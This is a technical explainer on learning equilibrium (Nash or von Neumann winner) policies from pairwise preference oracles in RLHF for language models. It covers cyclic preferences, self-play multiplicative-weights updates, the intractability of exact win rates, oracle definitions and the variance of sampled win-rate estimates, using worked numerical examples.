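# Learning equilibrium policies from a preference oracle by sampling and querying

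## Preference oracles, win rates and the policy that no rival beats

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a reward function that an engineer wrote in advance. Its modern form began in 2011, when two groups independently had learners infer an objective from comparisons between behaviours (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three-stage recipe for large language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives every response one numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning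 to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but still assumes an underlying score, as *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out.

A smaller family of methods uses the comparisons directly, without a score. They treat training as a game between two language models and look for a model that no other model beats on average.

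### Policies, oracles and win rates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This distribution is the policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability of the response y. To compute π(y), the model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The theory treats each prompt separately, so the formulas omit the prompt.

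A preference oracle compares two responses to a prompt. It may be a person, a model trained on people's comparisons, or a general-purpose model instructed to pick the better response. P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the oracle prefers y to y', and a query is one call to the oracle on one pair. Some oracles return the probability itself. Others return only a yes or no, where yes means that y is preferred and occurs with probability P(y ≻ y'). *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines its oracle this second way. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets P(y ≻ y') as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The only assumption everybody makes about the structure of P is that P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), which implies that P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

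Two averages do most of the work from here on:

- P(y ≻ π), the win rate of the response y against the policy π, is the average of P(y ≻ y') over responses y' drawn from π.
- P(π ≻ π'), the win rate of one policy against another, is the average of P(y ≻ π') over responses y drawn from π.

### Scores and cycles

The Bradley-Terry model converts a reward model's scores into preference probabilities through P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y) − s(y')), where s is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that an annotator perceives each score with random noise and picks the response that seems to score higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, and a response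 that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time.

If a prompt has just three possible responses, a, b and c, and the oracle gives P(a ≻ b) = 0.9, P(b ≻ c) = 0.8 and P(c ≻ a) = 0.7, then the preferences form a cycle. No scores can reproduce it, because they would have to satisfy s(a) > s(b) > s(c) > s(a). Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use the same impossibility to argue against reward models in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference in score equals the logarithm of the odds, so the first two win rates give s(a) − s(b) = 2.20 and s(b) − s(c) = 1.39. Response a would then score 3.58 points more than c and beat it 97% of the time, but its actual win rate against c is 30%.

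A reward model trained on this oracle will still assign scores, choosing those that fit the preferences least badly. If the three pairs occur equally often in the data, the maximum-likelihood fit puts a about 0.41 points above b and c, which tie. A language model that maximises this score always answers a and loses to c in seven comparisons out of ten. The scores also depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If the policy that generated the data had rarely produced b, nearly all comparisons would have been between a and c, and c would have scored highest. Munos and colleagues note that, in general, a reward model's scores depend on the policy that generated its training data, whereas P(y ≻ y') depends only on the two responses being compared.

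An oracle's preferences could be cyclic because individual people choose inconsistently, as they did in the experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) that Wu and colleagues cite. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) notes that a population can also have intransitive preferences even if every member's own preferences are transitive. But this cannot fully explain the example. Anyone with a consistent ranking of a, b and c agrees with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to 2.4, so the judge must itself be inconsistent, for instance by attending to accuracy in one pair and to tone in the next. The example exaggerates the effect to make it easy to follow, and how much of the cycling in real judges' answers is genuine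 is a separate and harder question.

### The equilibrium policy

Even if no single response beats all the others, a mixture of responses may still win at least half the time against any policy. A policy π⋆ with this property, P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π, is called an equilibrium policy, a Nash policy or a von Neumann winner.

Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many responses, because the game is symmetric. Two players each submit a policy; the first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any opponent, which is the maximum over π of the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π'). By von Neumann's minmax theorem, v is also the lowest limit that the second player can impose on the first player's win rate. By symmetry, the second player can guarantee itself a win rate of at most v, so that lowest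 limit is also 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2. Any policy that guarantees a win rate of 1/2 is an equilibrium policy.

In the three-response example the equilibrium is (1/3, 2/9, 4/9) for (a, b, c). Each response's win rate against that mixture is:

- a: 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/9 + 0.3 × 4/9 = 0.167 + 0.200 + 0.133 = 0.5
- b: 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/9 + 0.8 × 4/9 = 0.033 + 0.111 + 0.356 = 0.5
- c: 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/9 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.233 + 0.044 + 0.222 = 0.5

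No single response does better than a tie against this policy, so no mixture of responses does either. Each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two: 0.3 for a (the margin by which b beats c), 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c. Response c gets the largest weight because it beats a, and a beats b by the widest margin of the three matches.

Some rival beats any policy that is not an equilibrium. For example, let π = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The table gives the oracle's preferences and the win rates against π and against the equilibrium.

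| Response | against a | against b | against c | against (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | against (1/3, 2/9, 4/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The duality gap measures how much a rival can exploit a policy π. It is the highest win rate any rival achieves against π, minus the lowest win rate π achieves against any rival. A rival that always answers a has a win rate of 0.55 against this policy, so the gap is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Always answering a, the policy selected using the fitted reward model, has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

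Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in work on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options (two rankings of search results, for instance) and is told only which one the user prefers. Earlier work had mostly assumed that there is a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other, but often there is none. When a Condorcet winner does exist, it is also the unique von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues trace the idea back to social choice theory in the 1960s, where it is called the minimax winner.

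Another candidate is the Borda winner, the option with the best chance against a uniformly random opponent. In the example that is a, with 0.567. Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change the Borda winner. Adding a second copy of c changes the win rates against a random opponent to 0.5 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.475 for each copy of c, so b becomes the winner although no preference has changed. The equilibrium only splits c's share of 4/9 between the two copies. This is a practical advantage for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways.

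Munos and colleagues also argue for the equilibrium on grounds of diversity. They imagine three types of people in almost equal numbers, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent, whose combined preferences form a cycle. A reward model trained on them slightly favours one response. The optimised policy then gives that response every time, and a tiny change in the mix of people makes it switch to another. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the probability and changes smoothly with the population. This argument is persuasive for questions of taste, but giving each answer a third of the time would be much less attractive if the three types disagreed about a matter of fact.

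The guarantee also holds only on average. The equilibrium policy in the example answers b two times in nine, and b loses to a nine times in ten. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response some people love and others hate can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable, and that an equilibrium of expected win rates does not distinguish between them.

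When scores do explain the preferences, the equilibrium policy picks the highest-scoring response, as Swamy and colleagues observe. Munos and colleagues warn that even then, maximising scores and winning comparisons can favour different policies. This can happen when the choice is between whole policies. For example, a policy whose responses always score 5 has a lower average than one that scores 100 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, yet it wins about 60% of the comparisons between them.

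### Staying close to a reference policy

In practice almost nobody trains for the plain game. Developers start from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage of RLHF, and they charge each player for moving away from it. The charge is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π and is zero when the two policies coincide. The first player's payoff becomes

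J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref).

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned oracle is more reliable on the kind of text that the reference policy produces, and staying near a model already known to be safe may matter. They also prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz and colleagues write that equilibrium as a fixed point, which in terms of probabilities is π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ), where ∝ means "proportional to" and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that win more than others against the equilibrium get more probability than under the reference policy, and a smaller τ allows a larger change. The duality gap is defined as before, with J in place of the plain win rate.

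The KL penalty weakens the guarantee of a win rate of at least one half. Zhang and colleagues show that the penalised equilibrium has J(π⋆, π) ≥ 1/2 against every rival, but they note that this amounts to a win rate of at least one half only if the KL terms are negligible. They are not negligible in the example when π_ref = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1. The equilibrium is then about (0.440, 0.155, 0.405), and a rival that always answers c beats it 54% of the time. The rival still loses the penalised game because always answering c incurs a KL penalty of 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, which lowers its payoff to 0.41.

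### The self-play update

Repeatedly switching to whichever policy beats the current one by most does not find the equilibrium in this example. The best response to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is to always answer a. The best response to always answering a is to always answer c, the best response to that is always b, and the best response to always b is always a, so the cycle repeats forever. The duality gap goes from 0.10 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then returns to 0.4. Averaging the policies over the cycle doesn't find the equilibrium either, because the average gives each answer probability 1/3, and a beats that policy 57% of the time.

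An old remedy, fictitious play, answers the mixture of all past policies instead of the latest one. The mixture does converge to an equilibrium, but the learner has to keep every past policy and generate text from it, which for large models is expensive. The cheaper remedy is to move only a little at each round. The self-play update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

where π_t is the policy at round t and η is the step size. It is the exact solution of a compromise: among all policies π, it maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), the win rate against the current policy minus a charge for leaving it. As η grows the charge vanishes and the update turns back into the full best response, cycle included.

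At the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the win rates of a, b and c are 0.55, 0.375 and 0.525. One step with η = 1 multiplies each probability by the exponential of its win rate, which is 1.733, 1.455 and 1.690 respectively. The products are 0.867, 0.364 and 0.423, and dividing them by their sum, 1.653, gives the new policy, about (0.524, 0.220, 0.256). The probabilities of a and c have risen and that of b has fallen. Against the new policy, c has a win rate of 0.539 and a has 0.537, so c is now the strongest reply and its probability will grow by a larger factor than a's in the next round.

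The step reduced the duality gap from 0.10 to 0.078 but increased the divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π⋆‖π_t), from 0.0944 to 0.0970. The divergence cannot fall from any starting point here, because the equilibrium wins exactly half against every policy. Each step therefore changes the divergence by the logarithm of the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), minus η/2, which is never negative. The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards, more slowly when the step is smaller. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that a randomised version of the rule ends up concentrated near pure strategies, far from the mixed equilibrium.

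The average of the policies over many rounds does approach the equilibrium, provided the step is small. Freund and Schapire (1996) proved this for repeated games in general in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Their player keeps a weight on every option and after each round multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of that option's loss, with β between 0 and 1. With a loss of 1 − P(y ≻ π_t) and β = e^(−η), this is the self-play update. They developed the method further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), which Wu and colleagues credit as the framework for their own algorithm. A later survey, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describes the rule as a soft version of fictitious play.

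The usual method trains two learners against each other. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough here because the game is symmetric. Two copies that start out identical receive identical feedback and stay identical, so a single policy can play against itself. This avoids holding a second model in memory, which matters a good deal when models have many billions of parameters.

Munos and colleagues brought the equilibrium to the fine-tuning of language models, in work that first appeared in 2023. Storing an average of past policies is awkward at that scale, and the KL penalty helps with this as well. In the penalised game the update becomes

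π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

which pulls the policy back towards π_ref at every round, and with suitable step sizes Zhang and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges. Munos and colleagues obtain the same property with a variant that plays against a blend of the current and reference policies.

Zhang and colleagues call all of this planning, meaning calculation with known preference probabilities. They distinguish it from learning, where the oracle is unknown and one can only query it. Planning is trivial in the example because the preference table is complete and has three rows. With or without the penalty, the update requires P(y ≻ π_t) for every response y, and these values change at every round because π_t does.

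## Why exact win rates are out of reach and only queries are realistic

The self-play update depends on P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of each response against the current policy. With a language model, nobody can compute this exactly, for two reasons. There are too many possible responses to average over, even if developers knew every preference probability. And they usually don't know those probabilities, because they can only show the oracle a pair of responses and record its answer. These problems are separate, though papers often mention them together. A better oracle can supply the missing probabilities, but it makes the averaging no easier.

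### Summing over every possible response

The win rate of a response y against the policy π_t is P(y ≻ π_t) = Σ π_t(y') P(y ≻ y'), with one term for every possible opposing response y'. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, roughly the size current models use, and every response is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words. The sum then has 100,000^100 = 10^500 terms.

Nearly all possible responses are gibberish with negligible probability, but excluding them still leaves too many to sum over. If only two tokens were plausible at each position, about 10^30 responses would remain. At a billion preference evaluations per second, the sum for a single y would take about 40 trillion years.

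The update also needs such a sum for every y, because it multiplies each response's probability by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)). It then divides by a normalising constant,

Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

which is another sum over all responses, and each of its terms contains one of the earlier sums. With three responses and η = 1, Z_t was 1.653 and took one line of arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues call it intractable for a language model.

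Even with a complete list of win rates, the developer could only train the language model towards the new policy π_{t+1}. The developer can't set the probability of each response directly, because the model computes probabilities one token at a time from the weights of a network. To match π_{t+1} on the first token, the network would have to output, for each token, the total new probability of the 10^495 responses that begin with it.

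The normalising constant turns out to be the easier part. Comparing two responses cancels it:

log [π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y')] = log [π_t(y) / π_t(y')] + η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

Wu and colleagues instead approximate log Z_t by η/2, which is accurate when the step size η is small. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and their average over responses drawn from π_t is exactly 1/2 because a policy ties with itself. By Jensen's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma, log Z_t therefore lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. For η = 1, Z_t lies between 1.649 and 1.868, and the range is much narrower for smaller steps.

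Neither trick removes the win rates themselves. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) identify the average over the current policy as a main difficulty in implementing their theoretical algorithm.

The averages also go out of date. Even if a developer computed all of them for round t, one update would change the policy and therefore the weights in every sum. In the three-response example, a single step was enough for c to overtake a as the strongest reply. The individual preferences do not change, so an old comparison of a with b remains valid. But once the policy has changed a lot, a win rate against last round's policy is a poor estimate of the win rate against the current one.

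### Why a reward model avoids the average

A reward model scores a response once, and the developer can store and reuse that score however the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues describe their method as reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the current policy. They list one limitation of the method when there are prompts, which is that scoring a response takes at least two samples because the response must be compared with another.

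Methods that use reward models also have a normalising constant that requires a sum over all responses. With a KL penalty of strength τ, their target policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/τ). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) assumes a "planning oracle" that returns this policy for any reward function, and suggests approximating it in practice with techniques such as rejection sampling. The self-play update is harder to compute because its exponent is an average over 10^500 opponents, while s(y) takes only one evaluation of the reward model.

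*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) considers a game whose payoff is the log-odds, log [P/(1 − P)], instead of the win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y' are s(y) − s(y'). Averaged over opponents from π_t, this is s(y) minus the mean score of the current policy. That mean is the same for every y, so the opponents' scores drop out on normalisation, and the game splits into two separate reward-maximisation problems.

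When the payoff is the win rate, the average of σ(s(y) − s(y')) doesn't separate into one term for each policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the preferences are cyclic, no increasing rescaling of P will make it separate, because that would require scores that rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Planning and learning

In Zhang and colleagues' planning problem, the learner can look up the win rate of any policy against π_t, whereas in the learning problem it can only query the preference oracle. The planning problem therefore assumes that the learner knows P and can average over it.

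Ye and colleagues separate the computational problem from the statistical one more sharply. They describe the work of Munos and colleagues as a study of optimisation, meaning how to compute an equilibrium when the oracle is fixed and known. They themselves study the statistical question of how much data it takes to find the equilibrium when the learner has to estimate the preferences. To focus on this question, they assume a "Nash equilibrium oracle", a hypothetical routine that takes any preference function and returns its equilibrium policy. Their theorems therefore count queries but not computing time. For their experiments, they have to replace the routine with an approximate training procedure.

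The two obstacles combine into four situations.

| | A few possible responses | Everything a language model can write |
|---|---|---|
| P is known | Calculate the update directly | Sample opponents and evaluate P on each pair |
| P can only be queried | Query each pair many times and fill in the table | Sample opponents and query the oracle about each pair |

The worked example belongs in the top left. Dueling bandits with a short list of options belong in the bottom left. Ten options make 45 pairs, so an experimenter can ask users to compare each pair hundreds of times. Fine-tuning a language model always belongs in the right column, and its row depends on the oracle.

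### What a query returns

Under the strictest definition, which Zhang and colleagues share with Ye and colleagues, a query returns a single yes or no. Each repeat of a query about the same pair gives a fresh draw, so the learner can estimate P(y ≻ y') by averaging the answers. It cannot directly request P(y ≻ y'), a whole row of the preference table, or the win rate P(y ≻ π_t).

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an algorithm that repeats queries, for the case where preferences come from scores. It works with trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a learner passes through. A language model's response is a simple example. The algorithm asks the oracle to compare a new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory m times, averages the answers and converts the average into an approximate score. It does this only when the scoring functions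 that fit the past answers disagree about the new trajectory, so it can need far fewer queries than trajectories, and the paper counts the two separately. This saving depends on there being a score to learn, and comparisons with a fixed reference can't replace comparisons with a changing policy when the goal is to estimate a win rate against that policy.

Other definitions are more generous about the answer or stricter about the question.

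| Source | What one query returns | Which pairs the learner may submit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes or no | Any two responses |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes or no | Any two responses |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes or no | Any two responses |
| Swamy and colleagues | The number 2P − 1, from −1 to 1 | Any two trajectories |
| Rosset and colleagues | The probability P in theory, yes or no in practice | Any two responses |
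| Wang and colleagues, for preferences based on scores | Yes or no | Only trajectories that the learner generated |

When two responses are closely matched, a query that returns the exact win probability is much more informative than one that returns only yes or no. If P(y ≻ y') = 0.55, one query for the probability is enough to tell that y is preferred, whereas a single yes would be nearly as likely if P were 0.45. Ye and colleagues cite this difference in oracles to distinguish their work from that of Swamy and colleagues, who assume access to the probability.

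The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues makes an even stronger assumption, which they call full feedback. In each round, the learner observes its exact loss, already averaged over opponents. They extend the argument to bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the preference between two particular policies, and describe this setting as more realistic.

Rosset and colleagues start from a function that returns the preference probability for any prompt and pair of responses. In the practical version of their algorithm, they use one yes-or-no answer per pair because they consider access to the exact probability unrealistic.

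Wang and colleagues let the learner submit only trajectories that it actually produced, because people may be unable to give a meaningful answer about artificial inputs, such as images made of random pixels. For language models, this restriction rules out few queries that anyone would want to make, since the interesting opponents are the policy's own responses. But it would forbid the method of Rosset and colleagues, who include answers by GPT-4, a stronger model, among the responses they compare. The smaller model in training might never have written those answers.

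All the definitions with a yes-or-no answer treat repeated queries as independent draws, but real oracles don't always work that way. Somebody who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer, and if P means the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y, each new draw requires a new person. A prompted model set to give its most likely answer will give the same answer every time, so its P is in effect always 0 or 1, and repeating a query adds no information.

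### Queries and fixed datasets

Many preference datasets already exist, and using one is much cheaper than making new queries. But query access lets the learner choose a pair after seeing what its current policy produces. In a fixed dataset, somebody else chose the pairs in advance, usually from a different model's outputs.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy that generated the data answered b one time in a hundred and otherwise chose evenly between a and c. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would contain about ten comparisons of b with a and ten of b with c. The equilibrium policy answers b two times in nine, but the dataset provides almost no evidence about whether that frequency is right. A learner with query access could ask the oracle to compare b with a and c.

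Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learner with only a fixed dataset should fit a preference model to it and then query the model. Ye and colleagues warn that the policy will then exploit the model's mistakes on pairs the data did not cover. They propose instead to judge each policy cautiously, by the least favourable preference function that still fits the data reasonably well. The guarantee they prove is weaker when the dataset covers the equilibrium policy and its possible rivals less well.

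They then argue that this coverage is probably unattainable for language models. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability the initial policy did. They also measured a KL divergence of 456.4 between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Probability ratios multiply from token to token, so modest differences between two models at each token can produce an enormous ratio over a few hundred tokens. The ratio is also only an upper limit on the theorem's coverage term, which measures how far errors in the preference model can grow outside the data. A preference model that rates good answers correctly even in unfamiliar wording can do much better than this limit, but nobody can check from the dataset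 alone whether it does.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports using fresh queries. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 60,000 prompts, either once on a fixed set of comparisons or in three rounds with new comparisons each time. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter preference model, chose the three-round model's responses over those of the best fixed-data model 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the three-round model had a win rate of 17.67%, compared with 9.36% for the fixed-data model. However, the three-round method also drew four responses per prompt and ran a small tournament to find the best, which gave it more and better-chosen comparisons, so the gap cannot be attributed to freshness alone.

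Rosset and colleagues distinguish offline learning from purely on-policy learning, where the learner updates immediately on each new sample and then discards it. They use an intermediate "batched on-policy" scheme, in which they generate a large batch from the current policy, collect the answers, train on them for a while, and repeat. This is much easier to organise than purely on-policy learning, but towards the end of a batch the policy in training differs slightly from the one that produced the opponents.

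### People, trained models and prompted judges

How many queries a learner can make depends on who or what answers them. Zhang and colleagues generate eight responses per prompt and use 11 comparisons to pick the best and the worst, where comparing every pair would take 28. The first four comparisons produce four winners and four losers. Three more find the best winner, three find the worst loser, and the last checks that the best beats the worst.

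For 60,000 prompts, the tournament requires 660,000 comparisons, and comparing every pair would require 1.68 million. At one minute per comparison, a single pass through the prompts using the tournament would take one person 11,000 hours, or five and a half years of full-time work.

Delay is as much of a problem as the total. Wang and colleagues note that if every new sample needs a human verdict, training has to pause at every iteration. People are still the oracle whose preferences developers care about, at least in principle. Ye and colleagues add that the annotators may not be representative and that they make mistakes when short of time or attention.

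The usual substitute is a trained pairwise model. Ye and colleagues make one from an ordinary language model. They put the prompt and both responses into a template, label the responses A and B, and fine-tune the model to output the letter of the response that annotators preferred. The probability it assigns to the letter A then serves as P(y ≻ y'). They shuffle the order of the responses during training because such models can favour a response for its position.

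These models can be small. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, to train models with 7 and 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. If a prompt and two responses total 1,000 tokens, one comparison takes about 8 × 10^11 operations for PairRM and 1.6 × 10^13 for the larger judge. On a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second, that is roughly 8 milliseconds and 0.16 seconds. The 660,000 comparisons would therefore take about an hour and a half with PairRM or 29 hours with the larger judge.

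A machine comparison therefore costs much less than a human one, but still takes significant compute relative to the rest of training. Writing eight 400-token responses with an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. Eleven comparisons by a judge of the same size take more than three times as many, although writing is slower per operation because the policy must generate each response one token at a time.

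A general-purpose model with suitable instructions can serve as the judge without any preference training. Munos and colleagues propose starting with such a model and then refining it on human comparisons. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 directly. A large prompted judge takes more compute per query than a small trained one, and still more if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. If another company owns the model, the developer also pays by the token and cannot inspect the weights.

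One way to reduce the number of calls is to score each response separately. According to Wu and colleagues, Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4 assign numerical scores and built their preference pairs from the scores. Eight responses then need only eight calls. But a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle, so this method loses the cyclic preferences that general preference models are meant to capture.

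### When the oracle is a model the developer owns

A developer who has trained a pairwise model can evaluate it on any pair, as often as needed. If the aim is to find the equilibrium of that model's preferences, the oracle is known and the problem is planning. Each evaluation gives P(y ≻ y') itself, without label noise, so a second query about the same pair would return the same number.

Even with exact win rates for individual pairs, the update still needs a sum over all possible opponents. In the three-response example, the exact win rate of a is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which opponent is drawn from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The update uses the weighted average of these values, 0.55, which is easy to compute for three opponents but infeasible for 10^500.

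A preference model could make win rates easier to compute if it represented each response by a vector u(y) and computed P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + u(y)·A u(y'), where A is an antisymmetric matrix, so that swapping the responses changes the sign of the last term. The win rate against π_t would then depend on the opponents only through their average vector, so the same average could be used for every y. The learner would still have to estimate that average from samples again in every round. The template model of Ye and colleagues takes both responses together as input and has no such structure, so each pair requires a separate evaluation.

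Even with a trained preference model, finding the equilibrium of people's preferences remains a learning problem rather than a planning problem. On RewardBench, a test set with agreed better answers, the 8-billion-parameter preference model of Ye and colleagues picked the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning pairs but only 65.2% of the difficult chat pairs. They describe preference models as only locally accurate, meaning reliable on text like their training data, and training the policy moves its outputs away from that text. Their algorithm keeps querying the true oracle and refits the preference model after every batch.

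With any of these oracles, the learner can still draw an opponent y' from π_t and ask whether y beats it. The probability of a yes is Σ π_t(y') P(y ≻ y'), which is the win rate P(y ≻ π_t). One answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of that win rate, and getting it requires neither the preference table nor the sum.

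## Estimating a win rate from sampled responses

One yes or no about one random opponent is correct on average but tells the learner very little. Averaging several answers gives a steadier figure. To estimate P(y ≻ π_t), the learner draws K opponents y_1, …, y_K independently from π_t, asks the oracle to compare y with each of them, and averages the answers:

P̂(y ≻ π_t) = (o_1 + o_2 + … + o_K)/K.

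The sampled win rate of y is the average of o_k over the sampled responses y_k, where o_k is 1 if the oracle prefers y to y_k and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle returns probabilities, o_k is P(y ≻ y_k).

Each answer is unbiased, so the sampled win rate is too, for any K. Sampling more opponents only reduces its variance. This result requires the learner to choose y without using the answers, and some methods violate that condition.

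### Opponent noise and label noise

A binary answer varies for two reasons: the learner might have drawn a different opponent, and the oracle might have answered differently about the same opponent. The two contributions add up:

Var(o) = Var[P(y ≻ y')] + E[P(y ≻ y')(1 − P(y ≻ y'))],

where the variance and the average are both over opponents y' drawn from π_t.

In the three-response example with π_t = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), response a has win rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 against a, b and c, which average 0.55 under π_t. Sampling the opponent contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.35² + 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.0475, and noise in the label contributes 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.2. The total is 0.2475, which equals 0.55 × 0.45 because any yes-or-no variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p).

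| Response | Win rate against π_t | Variance from the opponent | Variance from the label | Total per binary query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 0.0475 | 0.2000 | 0.2475 |
| b | 0.375 | 0.0869 | 0.1475 | 0.2344 |
| c | 0.525 | 0.0419 | 0.2075 | 0.2494 |

An oracle that returns probabilities removes the label noise. For a, this cuts the variance about fivefold, so one probability is as informative as about five binary answers. For b, the reduction is less than threefold because b's win probability varies more across opponents.

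The standard error is √(variance/K). With five binary answers, it is about 0.22 for response a, which has a true win rate of 55%. Its sampled win rate would be 0.2 or lower in 13% of attempts. With five probabilities instead of binary answers, the standard error is just under 0.10.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from K queries has an error of ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2Kε²), for any oracle and any policy. For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, log(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 queries, are enough. This bound is conservative because it ignores the variance. For response a, a normal approximation gives about 380 queries if the oracle returns binary preferences, or 73 if it returns probabilities.

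Even so, nobody trains with 738 queries per response. Estimating the win rate of one response to each of 60,000 prompts would take 44 million comparisons. At 0.16 seconds per comparison, the rate used above for an 8-billion-parameter judge, that is 82 days on one processor, and the estimates would have to be repeated every round because the policy changes.

The fivefold saving also depends on the oracle giving moderate probabilities. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM, the small preference model that Wu and colleagues used, often gives win probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the two responses mean almost the same thing. When probabilities are that extreme, P(1 − P) is close to zero, so there is hardly any label noise to remove. Nearly all the variance then comes from sampling the opponent's responses, and a returned probability is about as noisy as a yes-or-no answer.

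### How accurate the estimate needs to be

A standard error of 0.22 looks hopeless, but it may be good enough for training. Suppose a network is learning to predict win rates by least squares, and f is its prediction for one response. If the target is an unbiased estimate P̂ instead of the true win rate P, the expected squared error is

E[(f − P̂)²] = (f − P)² + Var(P̂).

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is still P. The noise makes individual training examples unreliable, but over thousands of prompts the errors' effects on the network largely cancel. Methods that fit the policy's log-probabilities to sampled win rates rely on this.

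Putting a noisy estimate inside the exponential of the self-play update introduces a bias, because exp is convex. For response a, with step size η = 1 and five binary answers, the average of exp(P̂) is 2.5% higher than exp(P). Most of this bias cancels when the policy is normalised, since the estimates for a, b and c have similar variances, but it grows quickly with the step size.

Sampling error matters much more when the learner picks a single winner. If eight responses each have a true win rate of 0.5, and each is tested against five fresh opponents with binary answers, the highest of the eight sampled win rates will be 0.81 on average. More prompts do not help, because the learner picks the luckiest response on each one, which biases the estimate upward every time. If the learner needs an unbiased win rate for the winner, it can choose with one set of opponents and estimate with another,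 but this requires extra queries.

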